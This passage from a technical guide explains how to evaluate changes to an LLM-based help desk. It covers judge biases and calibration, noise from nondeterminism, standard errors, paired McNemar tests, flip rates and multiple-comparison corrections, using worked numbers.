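Judges tend to prefer longer answers. Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, found that the longer of two summaries won 74 percent of the comparisons that had a winner. After they made the models rewrite their summaries to a fixed length, the slightly longer one won 57 percent. Some of the original preference may have been justified, since a longer summary can contain more. To account for this, Mikhailov and colleagues compared judges with human raters, and ten of their twelve judges chose the longer answer more often than the raters did. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tests for length bias by taking the judge's accuracy on pairs where the longer answer is better and subtracting its accuracy on pairs where the shorter one is better. A result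 well above zero indicates a bias towards longer answers.

Order matters too when a judge compares two answers. When Zarei and colleagues swapped the two summaries being compared, judges picked the same position both times in 24 to 53 percent of forced choices. They usually favoured the position next to the original article in the prompt. Disagreements between the two orders fell by 44 to 65 percent when judges could answer "equal" and had to assess each criterion before choosing. This measures consistency, not accuracy, since a judge that always answered "equal" would have no disagreements. Stronger judges are less affected, but Yang and colleagues still saw one of their better judges change 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the order changed. A team that compares answers in pairs should run both orders and count a contradiction as a tie.

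Scoring each answer separately avoids the problem of order, but a judge may still prefer its own work. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested this in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* with programming problems, where running the code shows whether an answer is right. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed when the code was its own as when it came from an unrelated model. But 97 percent of all its verdicts were right, so the ratio compares rare errors. Part of the effect is probably that a model that misreads a problem when solving it may misread it again when judging. On HealthBench, which scores medical advice with less objective rubrics, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points. A panel of judges from different developers reduced the bias without removing it. The help desk should at least not use the assistant's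 own model as the only judge.

The judge's prompt can introduce its own bias. Many teams include sample verdicts to show the judge what they want. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the mix of "yes" and "no" among the samples. Samples that were mostly "yes" inflated the measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one set of questions and 15.6 on another, while samples that were mostly "no" had no comparable effect. This is easy to fix by using equal numbers of both and averaging over several selections of samples.

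### Calibrating a judge against people

To *calibrate* a judge is to measure its errors on answers that people have labelled. A team can do it in four steps:

1. Draw answers at random from both the baseline and the candidate, in every category that the judge scores.
2. Have people label each answer as a pass or a fail without seeing the judge's verdict. A labelling form that displays the verdict, like the one used for *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, pulls the labels towards it.
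3. Run the judge on the same answers and calculate its sensitivity and specificity for each version.
4. Read the disagreements, correct the rubric, and measure again on new answers. The revised rubric already fits the old ones.

It also helps to have two people label some of the same answers, so that the judge's agreement with people can be compared with people's agreement with each other. Yang and colleagues measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when agreement is at the level expected by chance and 1 when it is perfect. On PandaLM, the best judge reached 0.75 and people reached 0.92, so the judge had room to improve. On a set of technical support answers, the judge reached 0.62 and people only 0.56, which more likely means that the rubric is vague or the cases are debatable than that the judge is better than people. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026) warns that merging the labels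 of raters who disagree often makes judges appear to match or surpass humans.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that raw scores from judges in "almost perfect" agreement with people on rating scales could still produce many false findings of a difference between versions. This happens because a small bias in favour of one version does not average out, however many items the judge scores.

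### Correcting the pass rate

If a team knows a judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can estimate the true pass rate from the observed one. The judge passes most of the good answers and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

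*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Suppose a judge has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.80, and passes 80 percent of the baseline's answers and 83 percent of the candidate's. The corrected rates are 0.60 / 0.75 = 80 percent and 0.63 / 0.75 = 84 percent. The baseline's rate stays the same because the judge's errors cancel out. Of 100 baseline answers, the judge wrongly fails 4 of the 80 good ones and wrongly passes 4 of the 20 bad ones. The gain grows from 3 points to 4 because the judge's errors shrink the measured difference between versions.

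Now suppose the candidate writes longer answers and the judge catches fewer of the errors in them, so the judge's specificity on the candidate is only 0.70. The candidate's corrected rate is then 0.53 / 0.65 = 81.5 percent. The true gain is 1.5 points, not 4, and most of the apparent improvement came from the judge missing more errors.

The correction can therefore make a comparison worse if a team measures the judge's error rates on one version and applies them to another. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 on biology questions. One judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind. The judge was barely better than guessing at telling Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity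 and specificity on those answers added up to 1.09, and guessing gives 1. When the sum is close to 1, the correction formula divides by a number close to zero and magnifies every error.

Fiedler got better results from PPI++, which starts with the pass rate from a sample of the same model's answers labelled by people. It then adjusts that rate by part of the difference between the judge's pass rates on the full set and on the sample, using a smaller part when the judge is poor. In biology, PPI++ got the direction right but estimated a lead of about 14 points, because the judge was too weak for any formula to correct.

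Calibration also needs enough labels, particularly of bad answers. With a sensitivity of 0.9, a specificity of 0.7 and an observed rate of 30 percent, Lee and colleagues calculate that about 200 labels are needed for a 95 percent confidence interval (explained in the next section) narrower than 10 percentage points. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity was estimated from only three labels, and three of the four rates corrected with it fell below zero. Teams short of bad answers may be tempted to look for more among the answers that the judge failed. This makes the specificity look too high, because it leaves out the bad answers that the judge passed.

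If people have to label 200 answers anyway, the team could estimate the pass rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues found that this was more precise than using a calibrated judge on Chatbot Arena for all seven judges they tried, but a calibrated judge did better on an easier benchmark. The help desk has only 60 refusal items, so having people read all the answers in that category would be simpler than calibrating a judge for it. A judge is more useful for billing, where there are more answers to read and the team will probably test many versions.

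### When the judge itself changes

In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) tested whether newer models make better judges. The judges graded how relevant a passage was to a search query, from 0 to 3, and the researchers compared these grades with human grades from 2019 and 2020. They kept two prompts fixed and changed only the model. The UMBRELA prompt asks for a grade directly, while EXAM has the model rate how well the passage answers a list of questions and calculates the grade from those ratings.

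The table gives results for UMBRELA. The last column gives the negative flips as a share of all passages, over both years.

| Change of judge | Exact agreement with people, 2019 data | Correct grades lost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini | 55.8% to 35.6% | 28.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 | 58.1% to 42.8% | 22.6% |
| Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | 23.0% to 35.9% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite | 46.8% to 54.1% | 5.7% |
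| Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash | 42.7% to 47.6% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 45.0% to 46.7% | 2.3% |

Yu and colleagues describe the losses as shares of the older model's correct grades, but this can't be right for GPT. Losing 28 percent of those grades would lower agreement by about 16 points at most, and agreement fell by 20. If the 28 percent is a share of all passages, GPT-5 Mini got wrong about half of the passages its predecessor had graded correctly.

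The prompt mattered as much as the model. With EXAM, the same GPT upgrade lost only 11.5 percent, and agreement with people rose. But the upgrade from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash lost 11.5 percent with EXAM, compared with 4.8 percent with UMBRELA. Random variation explains little of this, since agreement varied by less than a tenth of a point across repeated Gemini runs.

After an upgrade, a judge can agree with human graders less often and still rank answers about as well. On the 2020 data, GPT-5 Mini's exact agreement with the human grades fell from 60.3 to 38.7 percent, but its correlation with them hardly changed (0.55 to 0.54). It seems to have ordered the passages about as well as before but drawn the lines between grades in different places. If a suite has a pass mark, that shift can change the pass rate even when the assistant hasn't changed.

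A team should therefore fix the judge's exact version and record it with every result, along with the rubric, the sample verdicts, the temperature and the code that reads the verdicts. The code is easy to forget. In the study by Jain and colleagues, 9.7 percent of verdicts were missing or unreadable, and repairing most of them cut the largest error of a majority vote from 14.8 to 4.8 points.

If the judge has to change, the team should rescore the old answers with the new judge before comparing any versions, which requires the harness to have saved every answer and not just its score. The human labels remain valid because they describe the answers. The team can therefore measure the new judge's sensitivity and specificity on the labelled answers without paying for new labels.

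## How to tell a real change from noise

In the fictional help-desk team's runs, the old prompt passed 320 of the 400 items and the new one passed 332, a gain of 3.0 percentage points. Before crediting the new prompt with this gain, the team has to find out how much the pass rate varies when nothing has changed.

### Why identical versions score differently

At temperatures above 0, sampling is the obvious reason the same prompt gets different answers, and one different token early in an answer changes the probabilities of every token after it.

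Even at temperature 0, rounding can change a model's answer. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can affect the total. If a machine keeps three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 comes to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still leaves 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 comes to 1.01. A language model's calculations contain very long sums, which graphics chips split up and add in parallel. The order depends on the type of chip, the number of chips that share the work, and the batch size (the number of requests processed together).

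Rounding matters most when two tokens are about equally likely. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports an example from two runs of the same question. In one run, the most likely next token was "know", at 49.75 percent, with "have" at 43.91 percent. In the other, "have" was the most likely, at 46.65 percent, with "know" at 46.64 percent, and the two answers diverged from there.

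Yuan and colleagues ran four small models at temperature 0 on twelve combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. With a common 16-bit number format, one reasoning model's accuracy on 30 competition problems had a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 9.15 points. On a set of 500 maths problems it was 1.04 points, partly because each problem counts for much less there. Switching to 32-bit arithmetic reduced the two figures to zero and 0.12, but used more memory.

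Customers of a commercial service usually can't choose the number format, and they can't control the batch size. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, quoted by Willison (2025), attributes nondeterminism mainly to changes in server load, which change the batch size. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) found in 20 identical runs at temperature 0 that even a fixed random seed and unchanged equipment don't guarantee a stable score.

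Small differences can grow larger when the model is an agent, because each step builds on the last. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested twelve combinations of model, agent software and temperature, with ten runs of each on the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst runs of the same combination differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the runs at temperature 0 varied no less than the others. On one task, two runs at temperature 0 produced the same first 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first searched a single file, the second searched a whole directory, and only the second fixed the bug.

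The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, about 2.1 points, so someone who runs the same agent twice can easily see an "improvement" of two points.

### Running the baseline against itself

The simplest protection is to run the baseline at least twice before testing any candidate, and to compare the runs as if they came from two different versions. Engineers call this an A/A test, and any difference between the runs is noise.

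In *LLM regression testing*, a post on a software company's blog, Arnob (2026) reports giving a small Llama model the same 150 school maths problems ten times at temperature 0.7. Its accuracy ranged from 81.3 to 86.0 percent. In 10 of the 45 possible pairs of runs, the scores differed by at least 3 points, so a team that treated a 3-point drop as a regression could have reported one when nothing had changed. A paired test, of the kind described below, flagged none of the 45 pairs.

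An A/A test should count flips as well as average scores. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, ran the same command twice on an unchanged Llama model. Of 5,000 maths problems, 162 flipped from right to wrong and 166 from wrong to right. The score moved by less than a tenth of a point, although 6.6 percent of the results had changed. On four of the other five benchmarks, no results changed. The maths results probably varied more because the problems need long written answers, which give a rounding error more chance to change the outcome. Some of the help desk's categories will probably also be noisier than others, so it is worth counting the flips in each.

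However, an A/A test uses the same items every time, so it can't show how much a score depends on which items are in the suite. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives an example with no randomness in the answers. Two models take a test of 100 true-or-false questions, and one gets 50 right and the other 52. Both would get the same scores on a rerun, but with a different hundred questions each score would typically shift by about five, so the lead of two means very little. Variation between runs is the only noise that matters if only those exact questions matter, as in a driving test with a published list of questions. For a help desk, variation between questions matters too, because the model will have to answer new ones from customers.

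### The standard error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a suite as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar items. He splits the score on item i into two parts:

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the average score the version would get over unlimited attempts at the item, and ε_i is the luck of this attempt. A pass rate can therefore be off because the suite is easier or harder than the pool, or because the version was lucky or unlucky in its answers. The two variances add up. With n independent items,

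Var(pass rate) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n,

where E[σ²] is the average variance of the luck term. Wang calls the two parts data noise and prediction noise. The square root of the total is the *standard error*, the typical distance between the measured score and the score an unlimited supply of similar items would give. For a pass rate p with one answer per item, the formula simplifies to

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n).

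For the old help-desk prompt, the standard error is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 400) = 0.020, or 2.0 points. A 95 percent *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, here from 76.1 to 83.9 percent. If the team repeated the test with many fresh suites, about 95 percent of the intervals would contain the true pass rate. Halving the standard error requires four times as many items.

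The team wrote and selected the help desk's items and decided how many each category should have, rather than drawing them at random from the pool, which is imaginary. The interval therefore describes other items made in the same way, and doesn't show whether those items resemble what customers will send next month.

### Related items

The formula also assumes that the items are independent, which many suites are not. DROP, a reading test, asks 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misreads a passage may get several questions about it wrong. Miller therefore adds a term for items in the same cluster:

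SE_clustered = √( SE² + (1/n²) Σ (s_i − s̄)(s_j − s̄) )

The sum covers every pair of different items in the same cluster, counted in both orders, and s̄ is the average score. If related items tend to pass or fail together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows.

Using Anthropic's models, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 on DROP, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. Because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of items, the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, accounting for clustering raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. On RACE-H, another reading test, it raised the standard error only slightly, from 0.46 to 0.51.

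A help-desk suite can have the same problem. Suppose the 400 items were 80 questions in five wordings each, and all five wordings always passed or failed together. The suite would then give only as much information as 80 independent items, and the standard error would be 4.5 points instead of 2.0. Invariance tests and templates both produce groups like this, so the suite should record which question each item came from.

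### Repeated answers and the temperature setting

A version can also answer every item K times. Averaging the K results reduces the luck in the answers but not the effect of the choice of items:

Var(pass rate) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Miller considers a case where the items' chances of passing are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The variance from luck on an item with chance x of passing is x(1 − x), which averages 1/6 across items. The variance between items, Var(x), is 1/12, so luck accounts for two-thirds of the total variance. Averaging two answers per item cuts the total by a third, four by half, and six by five-ninths. No number of answers can cut it by more than two-thirds.

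The answers to each item form a cluster, so the team has to average them before doing anything else. Kübler and colleagues point to the extreme case of a version that gives the same answer every time. Ten runs of that version contain no more information than one, but a test that treated them as separate items would count ten times as many flips and greatly overstate the certainty of the result.

Miller warns against lowering the temperature to reduce luck, under the heading "Don't touch the thermostat!" In his example, the questions are true-or-false and the chance of a right answer is again spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, a 70 percent chance of being right becomes certain success, and a 30 percent chance becomes certain failure. Var(x) therefore rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single answer at the old temperature (1/12 + 1/6). The team gains nothing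 and can no longer reduce the noise with repeated answers.

Lowering the temperature to 0 can also shift the average score. If the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly from one-third to 1, the average score is 67 percent at the original temperature and 75 percent at temperature 0.

Measurements support both parts of this argument. On a test of reasoning about program code, Wang found about the same total noise at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, but at 0.8 less of it came from the choice of questions and more from randomness in the model's answers. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding agent solved 31.4 percent of its tasks at temperature 1.0, the setting its developers suggest, and only 20.4 percent at temperature 0. Hardly anyone uses the agent at 0, so testing it there would have understated how well it works for most users. The help desk should run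 its suite at the temperature it will use with customers.

When the whole answer is a single token, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option, a better way to remove luck is to use the probability of the right token as the score. This requires an interface that returns token probabilities.

### Paired comparison

Two versions that answer the same items tend to find the same ones hard. A *paired comparison* takes advantage of this by calculating the difference in score on each item and then the standard error of those differences. With A and B as the two versions,

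Var(s_A − s_B) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2 Cov(s_A, s_B).

An unpaired comparison leaves out the last term, the covariance. This is correct when the two versions answered different items, but it overstates the noise when they answered the same ones. Pairing only requires the harness to save the result for each item.

Wang estimates how much pairing and repeated answers help on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. The table shows the smallest gap between two scores that would occur in fewer than 5 percent of comparisons between equally good models.

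| Comparison | Gap needed |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 8 points |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 points |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 2–4 points |

The two methods work well together because pairing removes much of the noise from the choice of questions, and most of the remaining noise comes from randomness in the answers. Wang found this pattern on most of the benchmarks he examined, across more than 100,000 pairs of models. Those benchmarks all tested correctness, so the pattern may not hold for refusals or tone.

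His results also support the rule of thumb that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the ordinary standard error of one model's score. This is useful when only average scores have been published.

### How many items a test needs

The *minimum detectable effect* is the smallest true difference that a test of a given size will usually find. Miller gives a formula for the number of items n needed to detect a difference δ:

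n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

In this formula, ω² is the variance of x_A − x_B, the true difference between the versions on each item. The σ² terms are the variance due to chance in each version's answers, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers per item. α is the accepted rate of false alarms, and β is the accepted rate of missed differences. For the usual choices of 5 and 20 percent, the z values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

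With ω² = 1/9 and no randomness in the answers, detecting a 3-point difference takes 7.85 × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 items. Miller concludes that new test sets should have at least 1,000 questions. That number is too low for most products because it assumes scores without randomness, such as token probabilities. If each version gives one sampled answer per item and σ² is 1/6 for both, the middle term grows from 1/9 to 4/9, and the test needs about 3,900 items.

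Collecting several answers per item can partly make up for having too few items. With the same values and only 198 items, the minimum detectable effect is 13.2 points with one answer per item and 7.5 points with ten.

Estimates based only on reruns are too optimistic about how small a change a test can detect. Arnob calculated from his A/A test that 150 items could reveal a change of 8.15 points with one run and 3.6 points with five. The second figure is the first divided by √5, so the calculation includes only random variation between runs. ω² is zero for two identical versions, but a real prompt change helps some items and hurts others, which makes ω² positive. A table by Bjarnason and colleagues has the same problem. It lists nine runs per agent as enough to detect a 2-point gain and 36 as enough for 1 point, but those numbers hold for the 500 tasks they used, not for fixing bugs in general.

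### Counting flips

When every result is a pass or a fail, a two-by-two table contains the whole comparison. For the help desk it looks like this:

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old prompt passes** | 298 | 22 | 320 |
| **Old prompt fails** | 34 | 46 | 80 |
| **Total** | 332 | 68 | 400 |

There are 22 negative flips and 34 positive flips. The *negative flip rate* is the number of negative flips divided by the number of items, here 22/400 or 5.5 percent. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) defined it for image classifiers. Two copies of one network, trained from different random starting points, both had an accuracy of 78.3 percent but differed on 10.4 percent of the images. (The section on fine-tuning covers variation between training runs.) *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP*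 (Cai, Mansimov and colleagues, 2022) applied the measure to language tasks.

Papers divide negative flips by different totals. Sheng and Lu's 2.6 percent for school maths is a share of the old model's passes. The same measure for the help desk is 22/320, or 6.9 percent. Cai and colleagues also use a share of the new model's failures, which they call negative flip impact. For the help desk that is 22/68, or 32 percent. Both help-desk percentages describe the same 22 items, so it is safest to report the counts.

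If the two prompts failed on unrelated items, about 54 of the 400 items would be negative flips (80 percent × 17 percent × 400). There were only 22, because both prompts mostly fail on the same hard items. Running the old prompt twice would also produce some negative flips, so the new prompt did not cause all 22. To find the real regressions, the team can run those 22 items several more times with both prompts. Rerunning only the new prompt would be misleading, because some of the old prompt's passes were lucky.

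Knowing the flip rate makes it easier to plan a test. Each item contributes a difference of +1, −1 or 0, so the variance of the differences is the flip rate minus the square of the average difference. With one answer per item, this variance can replace the whole middle bracket in Miller's formula. The table gives the approximate number of independent items needed, again allowing 5 percent false alarms and 20 percent missed differences.

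| True difference | Flip rate 7% | Flip rate 14% | Flip rate 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 210 | 430 | 870 |
| 3 points | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 |
| 2 points | 1,400 | 2,700 | 5,500 |
| 1 point | 5,500 | 11,000 | 22,000 |

The help desk's flip rate is 56/400, or 14 percent. Testing a small edit that changes few results takes fewer items than testing a change of model, even if both have the same effect on the pass rate.

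### The McNemar test

The 298 items that both prompts passed and the 46 that both failed can't help to show which prompt is better. The statistician Quinn McNemar based a test on this observation in 1947. If two versions are equally good, a flip is as likely to be negative as positive, like the toss of a fair coin. Kübler and colleagues use an exact one-sided form of the test to look for losses. With b negative and c positive flips, it gives the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would produce at least b heads:

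p = Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed from k = b to k = b + c

C(b + c, k) is the number of ways to get k heads in b + c tosses. Suppose there are 8 flips and 7 are negative. Of the 256 possible sequences of 8 tosses, eight have exactly 7 heads and one has 8, so p = 9/256, or 3.5 percent. This *p-value* is the probability of a result at least this bad if the versions were equally good, not the probability that they are equally good.

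A two-sided test also counts results that are equally lopsided in the other direction, which doubles the p-value here to 7 percent. The one-sided test is more sensitive to losses because it ignores gains. A team has to choose between them before it sees the results, because otherwise it can pick the one-sided test whenever that brings the p-value under the limit.

If each version has answered every item several times, the item scores are fractions and the coin-toss calculation no longer works, so Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test. It takes the difference in average score on each item, reverses the sign of each difference at random, and recalculates the overall average. After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is roughly the share of recalculated averages that are at least as large as the real one. The test also works for graded scores. On one question-answering benchmark, it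 gave a p-value of 0.00001 for a compressed model, while turning the scores into passes and fails first gave 0.042.

### Finding small losses in compressed models

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon developed their tests to check whether compressing a model to make it cheaper to run has also made it worse. The usual method is *quantization*, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. They tested 13 compressed versions of four models on up to six benchmarks totaling 25,282 questions. As a control, they reran one model four times with changes that should not matter, such as a different type of chip. These reruns flipped 1.3 to 2.8 percent of the results, and the tests correctly flagged none of the four reruns.

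The clearest demonstration came from an 8-billion-weight Llama model that used 8-bit numbers in its attention calculations, which relate the tokens of a text to one another. It had 1,241 negative flips and 1,042 positive ones, a loss of 0.79 points (p = 0.000017). Pairing made this loss easier to distinguish from noise, since it is less than twice the unpaired standard error of about 0.44 points but more than four times the paired one of 0.19.

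The flip rate alone would have been a poor warning. This version flipped 9.0 percent of the results, while another 8-bit version of the same model flipped 8.7 percent with no net loss (1,095 negative flips and 1,106 positive flips).

The paper also claims that the tests can confidently attribute a loss of only 0.3 points to real degradation. This claim rests on a 70-billion-weight Llama model, which had 453 negative and 395 positive flips on 20,282 questions, with a p-value of 0.025. The losses of 0.6 to 0.9 points are convincing, with p-values of about 0.00001, but the evidence for this smaller loss is much weaker. Among 13 compressed versions, one p-value of this size would not be surprising even if none had become worse. The 0.3-point loss may well be real, but a careful team would want to test more questions before relying on it.

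With several benchmarks, there is also a choice of how to combine them. Kübler and colleagues propose three ways:

- The *pooled test* adds up the flips from all the benchmarks and runs one McNemar test on the totals. In simulations it was the most sensitive when every benchmark had declined a little.
- The *max-drop test* measures how far each benchmark's share of negative flips lies above one half, in standard errors, and takes the largest value. It then simulates coin tosses for all the benchmarks to see how often chance alone produces a maximum that large. This worked best when only one benchmark had declined.
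- *Fisher's method* runs a McNemar test on each benchmark and combines the p-values into −2 Σ ln p. If nothing has changed, this sum follows a known distribution, chi-squared with two degrees of freedom per benchmark. Its sensitivity was between that of the other two.

They flag a version if any of the three p-values is below 5 percent. This catches more kinds of decline, but it can raise the false alarm rate from 5 percent to as much as 15 percent. The rate in simulations was lower. The 70-billion-weight model therefore had three chances to be flagged, and its other two p-values were 0.046 and 0.076. The next section covers corrections for running many tests.

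Since only flips affect the McNemar test, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing items that are unlikely to flip. They ran the smaller Llama model ten times at temperature 0.3 on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, and 5,604 questions got the same result every time. The reduced set had 6,807 questions, although removing 5,604 should leave 6,428. It still contained 86 percent of the flips from one compressed version and 89 percent of those from another, and the tests took little more than half the time.

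Removing stable inputs makes sense for compression, which affects the whole model slightly and mostly changes results that were already close. It is riskier for a prompt change, which can break something the baseline always got right. Most of the regressions that Ma and colleagues found were on inputs of this kind, so a team that had removed them would have missed many of the regressions. The pass rate on a reduced set also can't be used to estimate the pass rate on the full suite.

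### The help desk's result

The difference between the two prompts is (34 − 22)/400, or 3.0 points. Its variance per item is 0.14 − 0.03² = 0.139, so the paired standard error is √(0.139/400), or 1.9 points. Without pairing, it would be 2.7 points. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −0.7 to +6.7 points. The exact two-sided McNemar test gives a p-value of about 0.14, which means that if the prompts were equally good, 56 flips would split at least this unevenly about one time in seven.

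The new prompt is probably better, but the team can't rule out that it makes no difference or is slightly worse. The team also can't conclude that the prompts are equal, because the test could easily miss a small difference. With 400 items and this flip rate, the minimum detectable effect is about 5.2 points, and the test would miss a true gain of 3 points almost two times in three. The possible loss of 0.7 points is acceptable only if it falls within the non-inferiority margin, the largest loss the team agreed in advance to accept.

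To get a clearer answer, the team could expand the suite to about 1,200 items or collect more answers to the existing ones. An A/A test shows how much the extra answers would help, because the flip rate between two runs of the same prompt estimates how much of the 0.139 is luck. If both prompts had a flip rate of 8 percent, five answers per item would reduce the luck from 0.080 to 0.016 and the standard error from 1.9 to 1.4 points. If the old prompt's flip rate were only 1 percent, repeated answers would waste money and the team would need new items.

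None of this requires special software, but teams that don't want to write the tests themselves can use the free Python library described in *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026). It calculates paired tests, clustered intervals and sample sizes from a table of item results.

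## How to read the results category by category

The fictional help desk's new prompt gained 3.0 points overall, but the four categories changed by very different amounts.

| Category | Items | Old prompt passes | New prompt passes | Negative flips | Positive flips | Change in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing questions | 160 | 128 | 132 | 8 | 12 | +2.5 points |
| JSON extraction | 100 | 72 | 88 | 2 | 18 | +16.0 points |
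| Unanswerable questions | 80 | 68 | 59 | 11 | 2 | −11.3 points |
| Requests to refuse | 60 | 52 | 53 | 1 | 2 | +1.7 points |
| **Whole suite** | 400 | 320 | 332 | 22 | 34 | +3.0 points |

The suite's net gain of 12 passes combines a gain of 16 on JSON extraction with a net loss of 4 on the other 300 items. Half of the negative flips were on unanswerable questions, which make up only a fifth of the suite. A single instruction to always give complete output could explain both changes, because it would encourage the assistant to fill in missing JSON fields but also to answer questions that the help documents don't cover.

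### More categories, more false alarms

Before attributing the loss to the prompt, the team has to account for having tested four categories. If the prompt change had no effect and each test independently had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 percent. With 20 categories, it would be 64 percent.

The exact McNemar test gives fewer false alarms than this in small categories, because very few flips can't produce a small p-value. With three flips, as for refusals, the one-sided p-value is at least 1/8, even if all three are negative. Before any correction, a p-value below 5 percent requires at least five flips. Five negative flips and no positive ones give 1/32, or about 3 percent.

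Sture Holm published a simple correction for multiple tests in 1979. It keeps the chance of even one false alarm at 5 percent or less:

1. Calculate a p-value for each category and sort them from smallest to largest.
2. With m categories, multiply the smallest p-value by m, the next by m − 1, and so on. The largest is multiplied by 1.
3. Go down the list. If an adjusted value is smaller than the one above it, raise it to match. Cap everything at 1.
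4. Flag the categories whose adjusted value is at most 0.05.

The multiplier falls because each real change leaves one fewer category in which a false alarm could occur. Applied to the help desk's two-sided p-values, the correction gives:

| Category | Two-sided p | Multiplier | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON extraction | 0.0004 | 4 | 0.002 |
| Unanswerable questions | 0.022 | 3 | 0.067 |
| Billing questions | 0.50 | 2 | 1 |
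| Requests to refuse | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In a two-sided test, the gain in JSON extraction remains significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the loss on unanswerable questions does not. In a one-sided test for losses, unanswerable questions have the smallest p-value, 0.011, which becomes 0.045 after multiplication by 4, so the loss is significant. Because the same 13 flips count as a regression under one test and not the other, the test has to be chosen before anyone sees the results. A suite meant to catch losses should use the one-sided test.

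Another choice to make in advance is which version of the McNemar test to use. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* recommends the mid-p version for small pass-or-fail comparisons. This version counts only half the probability of the observed result, which makes it less conservative than the exact test. In simulations with a nominal false alarm rate of 5 percent, the exact test raised false alarms 1.0 percent of the time and detected 28 percent of the real differences. The mid-p test raised false alarms 1.9 percent of the time and detected 33 percent, although its false alarm rate reached 7.7 percent in the worst setting. For the unanswerable questions, the two-sided mid-p value is 0.013, or 0.039 after Holm's correction, so this test would flag the loss too.

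The correction has to cover every comparison the team made, including those it doesn't report. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to published scores for nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Ranking nine models involves 36 pairwise comparisons, and after correction for all of them, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. All three had the same adjusted p-value, 0.065, because of step 3. The smallest of their raw p-values must have been about 0.022, which would have been significant if it were the only comparison.

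Correcting for too many comparisons is also harmful. If the help desk had tested 20 tags and categories together, the corrected one-sided p-value for unanswerable questions would have been 0.22. It's better to name a few important categories in advance, correct for those, and treat everything else as a source of ideas to test on new items.

An adjusted p-value of 0.045 is hardly stronger evidence than one of 0.067, and in either case the sensible next step is to write more unanswerable questions. By Miller's formula, about 90 new questions would give an 80% chance of detecting an 11-point loss. The true loss is probably somewhat smaller, because the team is following up the worst of four results, and the worst result is usually partly due to bad luck. The same chance of detecting a 5-point loss would require about 500 new questions.

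### Weighting by traffic

Each category counts toward the overall pass rate in proportion to its number of items. To estimate how the change would affect users, the team should weight each category by its share of real requests. If w_j is category j's share of traffic and d_j is its change in pass rate, the weighted change is Σ w_j d_j. The table gives each category's contribution, in percentage points, for two possible mixes of traffic.

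| Category | Change | First mix: share | Contribution | Second mix: share | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing questions | +2.5 | 70% | +1.8 | 50% | +1.3 |
| JSON extraction | +16.0 | 20% | +3.2 | 15% | +2.4 |
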